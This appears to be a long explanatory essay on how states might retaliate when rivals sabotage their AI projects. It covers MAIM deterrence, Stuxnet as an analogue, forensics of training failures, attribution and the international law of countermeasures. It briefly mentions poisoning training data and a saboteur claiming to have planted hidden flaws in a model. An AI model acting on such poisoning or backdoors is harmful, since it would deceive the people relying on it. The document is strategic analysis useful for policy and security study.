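# How states retaliate when their AI projects are attacked

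## Attacks on AI projects and the replies open to the attacked state

An AI project is a state's or company's effort to build advanced AI, including the data centres, chips, electricity, data and staff it needs. Strategists have begun to discuss such projects as targets. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens the computing clusters that train and run military AI to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. Most of the writing deals with whether a state would attack a rival's project and whether fear of an attack would make the rival slow down, rather than with retaliation. The attacked government can hit back in kind, hit something else, rebuild where the attacker can't reach or do nothing, and its choice may decide whether one act of sabotage leads to a war.

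*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would go far beyond that. Some strategists believe that the first country to reach this level could dominate all the others. Sceptics answer that nuclear weapons would still protect the other countries, or that spies would soon steal the leader's advantage. A government that shares the strategists' view has a motive to attack a rival's project and to treat an attack on its own as very serious.

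### What a project consists of, and what a state can replace

Frontier models, the most capable AI models, are trained on many thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The chips sit in data centres that need constant cooling and can draw as much power as a city. Each training run produces model weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, and these fit in ordinary computer files. The project also depends on its training data, code and the researchers who know how to make a run succeed.

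Weights, data and code are the easiest to restore, taking only hours or days if the owner kept a clean copy elsewhere. A cut cable takes days or weeks to repair, a large power transformer can take a year or more to arrive, and a new data centre takes longer to build than most political crises last. Chips are the hardest to replace because very few factories in the world can make the best ones. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, judge the supply chain so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Experienced researchers are also hard to replace, though their colleagues share much of their knowledge.

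The damage from losing one data centre depends on what the owner has elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a state can move training to other sites while it rebuilds. A country with spare chips might lose weeks, while one that had put most of its chips in one place and could not buy more might lose years. Nobody has good figures for these delays. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how long a state would need to make its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability from different starting points.

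### Kinds of attack

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ranks possible attacks by severity. The mildest is a cyberattack on a training run or a data centre. Then come unattributed physical sabotage, the assassination of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid, and tactical nuclear strikes on the same targets. The most severe is a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics across a continent. Delaney thinks each is much less likely than the one before. Barnett and Scher add the poisoning of training data and interference with chip manufacturing, and *AI Sovereignty* adds propaganda that feeds local anger at data centres and at the power and water projects that serve them.

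Attacks at the bottom of this ladder are hard to answer because, unlike a missile strike on a data centre, they can leave a state unsure whether it was attacked. Covert degradation may look like bad engineering when a training run fails, or yields a weaker model than its designers expected, and nobody can say why. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Delaney notes that a saboteur might also deter an owner from using a model for sensitive work merely by claiming to have planted a hidden flaw in it.

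How seriously a state takes an attack will also depend on what the project was for. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) links this to how integral AI has become to the attacked state's military power, and leaves open whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in wartime. A single data centre may serve military and civilian purposes at the same time.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

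The best-known theory of such attacks is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of ASI could overpower its rivals, and that a state that lost control of ASI would endanger them just as much. It predicts that rivals will therefore sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, which they can do because frontier projects are large, hot, expensive and poorly guarded. It concludes that states, knowing this, will not make such a bid.

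Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offered this both as a description of where the great powers are heading and as an arrangement worth strengthening. The clearest trigger they name is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a recursion would need months or years to produce ASI, which would give rivals time to act. A worried state would begin with mild interference to show its discomfort, and threaten more serious action. The proposal also calls for talks about red lines, inspection of data centres and restraint in hardening them. Data centres would also be in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

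The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine, and the echo misleads. Between nuclear powers the fear of retaliation does the work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses that fear as a threshold. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I the cost the attacker pays in either case. The strike is worth making only if the prize exceeds

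$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If π, the chance of disarming the enemy, is one half, the prize must be worth more than 102. If π is one in ten, the prize must be worth more than 910, and the required value grows without limit as π approaches zero.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has no term for the attacked state's reply. The sabotage itself is supposed to deter states from racing, because it takes away what they hoped to win. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation" and compare it to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, also contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence on this point, and adds that a state that misread a rival's chip purchase could sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation.

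The theory barely covers what a sabotaged state does next. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a rival that keeps racing whatever the consequences. They expect it to spend heavily on hardening its sites, which would slow its research. They also expect it to reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate, and other states could then justify stronger measures. They do not work through the case of a rival that attacks in return.

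Yet this possibility affects whether a state would attempt sabotage at all. In Wildeford and Delaney's example, Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and so leave an American project alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes instead that an AGI race contains no credible second strike, because once the leader has AGI that obeys it, the follower has nothing left to strike with. That reasoning concerns a race that is already over. A state that loses its data centres halfway through the race still has its missiles, hackers and allies, so the saboteur has to take D into account.

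Opinions differ on whether the United States would use the replies open to it; Delaney puts the chance that it would back down at about 60%. Governments have said little on the question. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear posture on theft and sabotage a significant gap in American strategy, and recommends a detailed, mostly classified plan for officials and a shorter, vaguer public warning.

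Better security alone would not remove the problem. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) observes that if frontier projects became resistant to hackers and saboteurs, a rival determined to stop one would have only missiles left.

### The possible replies

The table sets out what an attacked government can do. The speeds are rough, and a government can choose several replies at once.

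| Reply | Aim | Speed | Deniability | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorb the blow | Keep the conflict small while repairs go on | Immediate | Full, if the attack is still secret | The attacker expects the next attack to be free as well |
| Impose sanctions or diplomatic penalties | Make the attacker pay without using force | Days to months | None | The penalty is too small to change anything |
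| Strike the attacker's AI industry | Cancel the advantage that the attacker gained | Hours by missile; up to months by cyber means | Some for cyber operations, none for missiles | Each side keeps destroying the other's data centres |
| Strike other sectors or countries | Hurt the attacker where it is weaker | Hours to weeks | Low for open strikes | New states enter the conflict |
| Act through proxies, such as militias or hacker groups | Cause harm while denying a part in it | Days to months | High at first | The proxy goes further than its sponsor wanted |
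| Rebuild faster and in secret | Recover lost ground beyond the attacker's reach | Months to years | High until the rival finds the site | Developers skimp on testing and security |
| Shut out inspectors | Hide the project and gain something to bargain with | Days | None | Rivals assume the worst and attack again |

A state can absorb an attack more easily if it has prepared for one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) urge the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive the transition to AGI however the race goes. Their colleague Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience gives an attacked government time. If its researchers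 can resume work on other machines the same week, it can find out who was responsible before it does anything irreversible.

Any of the forcible replies can escalate the conflict vertically or horizontally. Vertical escalation means using more destructive means, or causing more harm, than before. In an extreme case, as Wildeford and Delaney read the American nuclear posture review of 2018, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear weapon. Horizontal escalation widens the conflict to new places, sectors or countries. Either kind can occur without the other. In June 2025, Iran answered American bombing of its nuclear sites by firing missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that American forces use. The attack drew in the territory of a third country but did little physical damage.

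### The cases

No state has openly attacked another's frontier AI project in order to stop it. The evidence on retaliation comes from neighbouring events:

- June 1981: Israeli aircraft destroy Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad.
- September 2007: Israeli aircraft destroy a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in eastern Syria.
- 2010: Security researchers discover Stuxnet, malicious code that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium-enrichment plant.
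- July 2020: An explosion wrecks a centrifuge-assembly building at Natanz.
- April 2021: Sabotage cuts the power at Natanz and damages more centrifuges; Iran blames Israel.
- April and October 2024: Iran and Israel strike each other's territory directly.
- June 2025: Israel and then the United States bomb Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran fires missiles in return.
- 2026: The United States and Israel fight a wider war with Iran, during which Iranian strikes hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf.
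- September and October 2026: Russia and Ukraine strike each other's data centres.

Osirak and al-Kibar were each a single state-owned building that the owner could not copy, and neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons to threaten Israel with. A frontier AI project may be spread over many sites and several companies, and in the case strategists fear most, the United States against China, both sides have nuclear weapons. Of the attacks on the list, Stuxnet most resembles the covert corruption of a training run, because the centrifuges failed for reasons their operators did not understand. But a state cannot restore broken centrifuges from a backup, as it could a training run.

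The explosions at Natanz in 2020 and 2021 were also sabotage of a state programme, but Iran was not racing its attackers to a technology that neither side yet had, so losing a month did not give Israel a lead. In an AI race, a month's delay might give the attacker a lead, and the victim would feel more pressure to retaliate quickly, perhaps by slowing the attacker's own project.

The exchanges of 2024 followed Israel's bombing of an Iranian consular building in Damascus and, in the October round, the killing of Iran's allies. Neither was an attack on a technical project, but the exchanges are useful for seeing how two states sized their replies. The bombing of June 2025 is closest in purpose to the sabotage that MAIM describes, because the attackers said openly that they meant to stop a programme. Iran, however, was much the weaker side and could not easily reach a comparable programme belonging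 to its attackers. The war of 2026 went well beyond the nuclear sites, and the Amazon buildings were commercial facilities in third countries. Russia and Ukraine did aim at data centres, but they were in the fifth year of a war and needed no new reason to strike each other, and neither was close to the frontier of AI.

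## Finding out what happened and who did it

Before a government can choose a response, it has to know whether someone attacked its AI project. Covert sabotage can look like an ordinary fault for years, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. If there was an attack, the government must work out how much damage it caused, identify the attacker and decide who should see the proof.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Natanz enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin at very high speed. Iran's standard model, the IR-1, was an old and fragile design, and up to 10% of them could break in a normal year, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). The plant had a system that isolated a broken centrifuge so that the others could keep running, and each isolated machine appeared as a grey dot on the control-room screens. The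 staff were used to these dots, which appear even in official photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008, as Langner points out in *To kill a centrifuge*.

An early version of Stuxnet was active by late 2007. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. In 2007, somebody uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malicious code, but no antivirus company understood what it was.

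The attackers released a new version in June 2009. A month later an engineer at an infected Iranian contractor complained on an online forum about an error that seemed to spread by flash drive. He and his colleagues scanned their machines for viruses and found none, as Zetter recounts in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*. Between June and November the number of centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz fell by 984, to 3,936. In January 2010 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) noticed that centrifuges were failing at an unprecedented rate. Apparently neither the inspectors nor the Iranian technicians knew why.

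Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges that winter, most likely in a single section of the plant. Albright and colleagues considered one innocent explanation, that the section had received a badly made batch. They thought this possible, but it did not explain why the machines had lasted so long before breaking. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, which hid the losses.

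In June 2010 a Belarusian security firm found Stuxnet while investigating why some ordinary computers in Iran kept crashing. Iran admitted that Stuxnet had infected personal computers at its Bushehr power station but denied any harm to the nuclear programme. In mid-November it halted enrichment at Natanz without giving a reason. On 23 November Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic agency, said that Westerners had sent a virus more than a year earlier and that Iran had stopped it before it did damage. Six days later Ahmadinejad conceded that malicious software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", and blamed Israel and the West, as Zetter (2010) reported in *Iran: Computer Malware Sabotaged Uranium Centrifuges*.

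Iran's public admission therefore came five months after the discovery and about three years after the first version began operating. Its leaders may have known earlier. Even the link between the malware and the broken centrifuges is inferred, and Langner accepts that the 2009 problems could in theory have had another cause.

### Ordinary failures in AI training

Large training runs also break down all the time. In most of them, thousands of chips work in step, so one failure stops the whole job, and engineers restart it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The best-known figures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Staff had to intervene significantly by hand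 only three times.

Clusters have grown since then. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that Meta can expect a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, or 80 a day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a lower estimate of one every half hour.

Most of these failures produce an error message that identifies the faulty part, but some do not. Over three months, ByteDance's monitoring system identified 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones, in which a job froze, slowed down or otherwise went wrong for no clear reason. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) shows that one symptom can have several causes. Of 62 crashes from illegal memory access, 21 came from the infrastructure and 41 from the engineers' own code. ByteDance's engineers also restarted jobs 9,582 times to change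 code or data. If a run fails just after such a change, it is hard to tell whether the change or a machine caused the failure. It would be harder still to tell whether a bad line of code was a mistake or the work of an insider.

Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without any error signal, is the natural fault that most resembles covert sabotage. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites an estimate by Google that it had one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found in experiments on faulty hardware that a model's weights could drift from their correct values while its training loss, the usual measure of progress, looked much the same. *TrainSDC* (2026) warns that the damage may show up only later, or stay hidden and leave a worse model.

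Finding the source of a fault takes time. On a job with about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. The investigations took from several hours to several days. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines causing one silent fault.

Commercial habits make sabotage harder to investigate later. Idle chips are expensive, so ByteDance's system removes a whole group of suspect machines and restarts the job without establishing exactly what went wrong. This makes sense when nearly every failure is accidental, but if someone suspects sabotage a month later, investigators will want the discarded hardware, the logs and the old checkpoints. A government that hopes to recognise sabotage would have to make developers keep them.

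### How much a suspicious sign proves

Suppose that one failure in 10,000 is sabotage. This number is only an illustration, since nobody has published a real rate. Suppose also that investigators know of a forensic sign, such as an unexplained gap in a log, that appears in 95% of sabotage cases and 1% of ordinary faults. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of sabotage once they have found the sign:

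$$P(\text{sabotage}\mid\text{sign}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094$$

A failure that shows this sign has a less than 1% chance of being sabotage, although the sign looks like strong evidence. Among 10,000 failures, one is sabotage, but about 100 ordinary faults show the same sign. At Meta's rate of 80 failures a day, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have 10,000 failures in 125 days, and its investigators would face a false alarm on most of those days.

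A more sensitive test hardly helps. Even if the sign appeared in every case of sabotage, finding it would still mean only a 0.99% probability of sabotage. Investigators need signs that ordinary faults rarely produce, or several independent signs.

| Evidence | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.01% |
| One sign, as above | 0.94% |
| Two independent signs of the same strength | 47% |
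| Three independent signs of the same strength | 99% |
| One sign that appears in only 1 fault in 10,000 | 49% |
| One sign, as above, if 1 failure in 100 is sabotage | 49% |

Investigators can easily overestimate how independent the signs of an attack are. A failing disk can corrupt both a log and a checkpoint, and an investigator who counts these as two separate signs has missed their common cause.

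At Natanz, the broken centrifuges were weak evidence of sabotage because centrifuges broke anyway. The malware was much stronger evidence because a mechanical fault could not have produced it. It also contained a motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, the same figure a government official had given for the IR-1 centrifuge in a 2008 interview. However, Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the equipment the code searched for.

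In an AI project, comparable evidence would be unauthorised code, stolen passwords or an intercepted order. Repeating the work can also help investigators find the cause. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that runs identical training steps on many servers and compares the results to find any server that gives a different answer. If the error occurs on only one server, it points to a hardware fault, although someone could have tampered with the hardware. If the same software produces the error on healthy machines, the fault is in the code, and investigators can look up who changed it.

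The last row of the table shows how strongly the conclusion depends on the government's earlier estimate of the chance of sabotage. During a crisis, it may reasonably think sabotage more likely. But it makes a mistake if it counts a rival's hostility twice, first to raise that estimate and again as confirmation once the sign turns up.

### Assessing the damage

The most visible damage from an attack may not be the worst. After the power failed at Natanz in April 2021, David Albright told The Intercept (2021) that the saboteurs had more likely aimed to damage the centrifuges than to cut the electricity, which some journalists had assumed was the goal. Engineers can restore power quickly, but centrifuges have to slow down gradually and can shake to pieces if they stop suddenly.

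When a training run has been corrupted, the main question is when the corruption began. If it began yesterday, the developer can return to yesterday's checkpoint and lose a day's work, but if it began two months ago, every checkpoint since then is suspect, along with any other model that learned from the corrupted one. Searching the weights may not reveal the corruption. In one case of silent corruption at Meta, the fault affected 32 of two trillion parameters. Engineers noticed because the values had jumped by more than ten million, and a careful saboteur would avoid such an obvious change. Because a saboteur can bluff about hidden flaws, as Delaney noted, the damage assessment has to cover lost trust as well as lost work.

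An attacked government may also play down the damage to avoid looking weak, or exaggerate it to justify a harsh reply. Iran played down its damage in 2010, though the IAEA's figures implied a far more serious disruption. Either way, an attacked government's leaders need an honest private estimate, because the size of a lawful reply depends on the injury.

### Naming the author

Officials can prove that a failure was sabotage without knowing who was responsible, and their uncertainty about the two questions compounds. If they think there is a 90% chance that a failure was sabotage, and an 80% chance that a particular state was behind any sabotage, they should be only 72% sure that this state attacked them.

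CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)* reproduces a French government statement that lists investigators' usual clues, including which computers the attackers used and where, their methods, when they were active and what effects they seem to have wanted. The statement also calls attribution "a national political decision". Intelligence agencies can estimate how likely it is that a given state was responsible, but ministers have to decide whether that is enough to act on.

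Stuxnet's code considerably shortened the list of suspects. If Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's makers knew details of the plant's equipment that even the IAEA did not have, which suggested a capable intelligence service. Ahmadinejad blamed Israel and the West in November 2010, and in January 2011 the *New York Times* reported that Stuxnet was a joint American and Israeli project. Few other governments had both the skill and the motive. Motive would be less useful for identifying an attacker in an AI race, where several rival states and companies could gain from a delay to the leading project. A disgruntled employee might also cause the same failure, and some states hide behind invented hacker groups.

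Holding a state legally responsible for a hack also requires a link between the hacker and the state, and the hacker's nationality is not enough. According to Just Security's *France's Major Statement on International Law and Cyber*, the French position draws on Articles 4, 5 and 8 of the international articles on state responsibility. These cover a state's own organs, bodies that exercise governmental authority, and people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. An attacked government may be sure which group broke into its data centre but unable to show who gave the orders.

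### Deciding what proof to show, and to whom

A government that complains privately to the attacker needs to reveal very little, because the attacker already knows what it did. Allies will want to see intelligence before they join sanctions, though they can keep it secret. The public and the UN Security Council can judge only what the government publishes, and publication may reveal how its spies obtained the evidence or where the project's security is weak. A government also can't always keep an attack quiet. Foreign security companies were analysing Stuxnet in public while Iran was still denying that the worm had done any harm.

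Courts can require more proof of who carried out an attack than governments expect. American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in October 1987, after a missile hit the tanker *Sea Isle City*, and again in April 1988, after a mine damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts*. The United States claimed self-defence. The International Court of Justice (2003) held that the United States had not proved that Iran attacked the tanker. It also found the evidence that Iran was responsible for the mine inconclusive, even though American forces had found moored mines with Iranian serial numbers in the same area.

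The International Court of Justice has never fixed a clear standard of proof for self-defence cases. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* concludes that one seemed to be emerging until a 2005 judgment left the matter unclear again. Judge Rosalyn Higgins, quoted in the legal submission *Annexe 4* (2015), saw general agreement that a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence. Governments can apply a similar rule when they retaliate. Moderate confidence may be enough for a trade restriction, which they can cancel if they turn out to be wrong, but a missile strike calls for near certainty.

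### Countermeasures

A state that is still unsure who attacked it can respond with acts that would be lawful even without an attack. It can reduce diplomatic contacts, end voluntary aid or impose an embargo that breaks none of its treaties. Lawyers call these unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as freezing another state's assets in breach of an agreement. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its articles on state responsibility:

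- The other state must have committed an unlawful act against the state that responds.
- The measure must target only that state, and its purpose must be to make it stop or pay reparation.
- It must not involve the threat or use of force, or violate fundamental human rights or the inviolability of diplomats.
- It must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", given the gravity of the act and the rights at stake.
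- The injured state must first demand that the other comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.

A state may take countermeasures even after the sabotage has ended, because they may also seek reparation. They must stop once the other state has complied. They must also pause if the unlawful act has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the other state obstructs the proceedings.

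A state cannot bomb an attacker's data centre as a countermeasure, because that is a use of force. A cyber operation that disconnected the data centre for a week might qualify if its effects fell short of force. Destroying the only copy of a model's weights would be much harder to defend, since the International Law Commission treats irreparable damage as a possible sign of punishment. If the attacker's chips were in a third country, the measure could also breach duties owed to that country, and the original sabotage would not excuse that breach.

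The reply does not have to match the attack in kind, though a measure in the same field is easier to justify. Proportionality does not require equal losses either. In 1978, France stopped an American airline from switching to a different size of aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted the harsher American measure because the dispute involved an important principle as well as money. A state whose AI project had lost two months could similarly argue that it had lost a lead over its rival as well as the money spent on repairs. The attacker would reply that nobody can measure such a lead.

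A state that takes countermeasures acts "at its peril", according to the commission's commentary, and an honest mistake does not excuse it. If the supposed sabotage was in fact a faulty batch of chips, the countermeasure is itself unlawful, and the state may be responsible for it.

### Self-defence and the dispute over cyberattacks

A state can lawfully use force without the Security Council's approval only in self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and requires the state to report its actions to the Security Council. The force must also be necessary and proportionate.

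A missile strike on a data centre would normally count as an armed attack, but cyber operations are harder to classify. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice ruled that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, judged by their "scale and effects". According to CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, a cyber operation undoubtedly meets this test only if it kills or seriously injures people or significantly damages property. The United States takes the unusual view that any illegal use of force is enough, so it could claim a right to respond with force in cases where most other governments would not.

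Stuxnet falls near the threshold for an armed attack. It appears to have destroyed equipment, but it killed nobody and the plant went on working. The *Tallinn Manual* of 2013, a study of how international law applies to cyber warfare, reports that some of the lawyers involved thought Stuxnet amounted to an armed attack, but that the group did not agree.

A corrupted training run would be even more doubtful as an armed attack. It might waste months of work and billions of dollars without breaking a single machine, so under the usual reading it would probably not qualify. It could still be an unlawful act that justifies countermeasures. France, for example, holds that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty without physical effects. But Just Security notes that the French position leaves unclear whether slowing a system down would be enough, and covert sabotage of a training run might do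 little more than that.

According to the International Law Commission, a state that mistakenly acts in self-defence has no more legal protection than one that mistakenly takes countermeasures. A state that bombed a rival's data centre after mistaking a hardware fault for sabotage would therefore have used force unlawfully.

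## Choosing between absorbing the attack and answering it

A government that knows who sabotaged its AI project still has to decide whether to punish the attacker. It can instead absorb the attack, which means repairing the damage and at most protesting. Syria absorbed the bombing of its reactor in 2007, Iran absorbed Stuxnet in 2010, and most known cyber operations between rival states draw no reply in cyberspace. Strategists disagree about whether a great power would show the same restraint if it expected the project to decide the balance of power.

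### What silence saves and what it risks

A government that keeps quiet avoids the risk that its reply will start a wider war. It also leaves the attacker unsure whether the sabotage worked, which a public accusation would confirm. Silence also gives engineers time to repair the damage and close the gap that let the saboteur in.

The main danger of absorbing an attack is that the attacker will try again, because it faced so few consequences the first time. Other rivals may hear of the attack and conclude that they can do the same. Allies may wonder whether the government would do much to defend them if it doesn't respond to an attack on its own data centres.

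A simple inequality brings these considerations together. Let *a* be the chance of another serious attack, from anyone, if the government absorbs this one, and *r* the chance if it answers. *L* is the loss from another attack. *B* is any direct gain from the reply, such as slowing the rival's own project, and *C* is the cost of carrying it out. The reply adds *w* to the chance of a wider war, which would cost *W*. Answering is the better choice when

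$$(a-r)L + B > C + wW$$

Suppose that a reply would cut the chance of another attack from 60% to 40%, that the loss would be 100 units from another attack and 2,000 from a war, and that *B* and *C* cancel out. The reply is then worth making only if it adds less than one percentage point to the risk of war. If leaders believe that the project will decide the balance of power, they may put the loss from another attack at 1,000 units, and would accept up to ten points of added risk. If the reply would not make another attack less likely, they should accept no added risk. The numbers are invented, but they show how two governments could suffer the same damage and choose differently.

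| Question | Absorbing looks better if | Answering looks better if |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows about the attack? | Only the two governments | Allies, investors and voters |
| How long will repairs take? | Weeks, because the state has spare chips | Years, while the rival pulls ahead |
| Can the attacker do it again? | Engineers have closed the gap | The same weakness remains |
| How sure is the attribution? | Several states remain suspects | The evidence would convince allies |
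| Can the reply stay small? | The only available replies are drastic | A limited and reversible reply is ready |

### Syria's silence in 2007

Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor at al-Kibar shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007. Syria's state news agency reported that air defences had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped munitions on empty land and done no damage. On 1 October President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that the bombs had hit an unused military building. He said Syria kept the right to retaliate but did not have to answer bombs with bombs. Within weeks Syrian workers demolished the ruins, and later put up a new building on the site.

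Silence suited Assad because Syria had hidden the reactor from the IAEA, and complaining about its loss would have meant admitting that it existed. Israel helped by also staying silent, and no war followed. In his memoir *Decision Points*, President George W. Bush recalls that the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted secrecy to avoid forcing Assad to retaliate. The United States published its evidence only in April 2008, and Israel did not officially admit the strike until 2018.

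Syria's restraint did not end Israel's covert campaign. In August 2008 a sniper killed Muhammad Suleiman, a general close to Assad whom Western officials linked to the reactor. A leaked US National Security Agency document later attributed the killing to Israeli naval commandos.

A commercial AI project could hardly disappear as quietly as the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed. Customers notice within minutes when a large data centre fails, and thousands of employees and suppliers know what was there. A secret military cluster would be more like the reactor. Syria also never rebuilt its reactor, so Israel had no reason to bomb it again. A state that absorbs an attack to stay in an AI race will soon have something else for its rival to attack.

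### Iran's public response in 2010

Iran could not keep Stuxnet secret, so its officials downplayed it. In November 2010, Ahmadinejad admitted that it had affected some centrifuges but made the damage sound trivial. In October, the intelligence minister had announced the arrest of several "nuclear spies". Iran took no known action against the United States or Israel over Stuxnet that year.

Playing the attack down may have kept Iran's enemies unsure how well the code had worked, but it did not make the country's scientists any safer. On the day of Ahmadinejad's admission, bombs attached to cars in Tehran killed one nuclear scientist, Majid Shahriari, and wounded another, Fereydoon Abbasi. By January 2012, assassins had killed two more people whom Iran or foreign reports connected with the programme. It is hard to know whether a harsh reply to Stuxnet would have prevented these attacks, because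 the killings had begun in January 2010, before anyone had found the code.

Iran's restraint was also temporary. In 2012 hackers linked to the Iranian government attacked American banks and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Iran had probably lacked the skill to do this in 2010. A few quiet months are therefore weak evidence that a sabotaged government has accepted the loss.

Neither government retaliated immediately, even though the projects they were protecting mattered a great deal to the regional balance of power. But both were much weaker than their attackers, so the two cases don't show whether the governments preferred restraint or lacked good options.

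### How often cyberattacks draw a reply

In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, using a dataset they built with Ryan Maness. They looked for a cyber reply from the target within a year of each operation and found none in 184 cases (68%).

| Type of operation | Number | Drew a cyber reply within a year |
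|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 148 | 41 (28%) |
| Disruption, such as flooding a website with traffic | 89 | 30 (34%) |
| Degradation, which damages or destroys part of a network or its functions | 35 | 17 (49%) |

Sabotage of an AI project would count as degradation, so the overall figure should be little reassurance to a saboteur. With only 35 cases, the true rate of reply could plausibly be anywhere from a third to nearly two-thirds.

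Valeriano and Jensen write that replies rarely raise the severity of an exchange, but in their table 30 of the 88 replies were more severe than the operation they answered. Nearly all of these 30 followed minor operations. Of the 28 replies to operations that scored 4 or more for severity, only one was more severe than the original.

The dataset records no response when a government answered a hack by other means, such as sanctions or criminal charges. It also leaves out whatever both sides kept secret, and it contains few destructive operations. A later version has 433 incidents, of which 61% were espionage and 28% simple disruption, according to Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*.

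Valeriano and Jensen conclude that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them". The finding about deterrence matters most to a government considering hacking back. If its reply would not make another attack less likely, *a* and *r* are the same, and only the direct damage to the rival can justify the reply.

### Experiments on retaliation

Past incidents differ in both the weapon and the harm, so they cannot show which of the two restrains the victim. In a 2019 survey experiment, *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks on the United States to members of the American public. They varied whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means but kept the effects the same. Respondents were more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after the other kinds.

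The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes another experiment, which offered 800 online respondents a range of responses to a crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose escalatory offensive options. In a related game, players acting as Chinese leaders tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

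The Kreps and Schneider result suggests that a government would find it easier to stay quiet about a corrupted training run than about a missile strike that caused the same delay. But the result comes from online respondents, who would not be held responsible for losing a lead in AI and may think differently from a president's advisers.

### Why cyber operations escalate poorly

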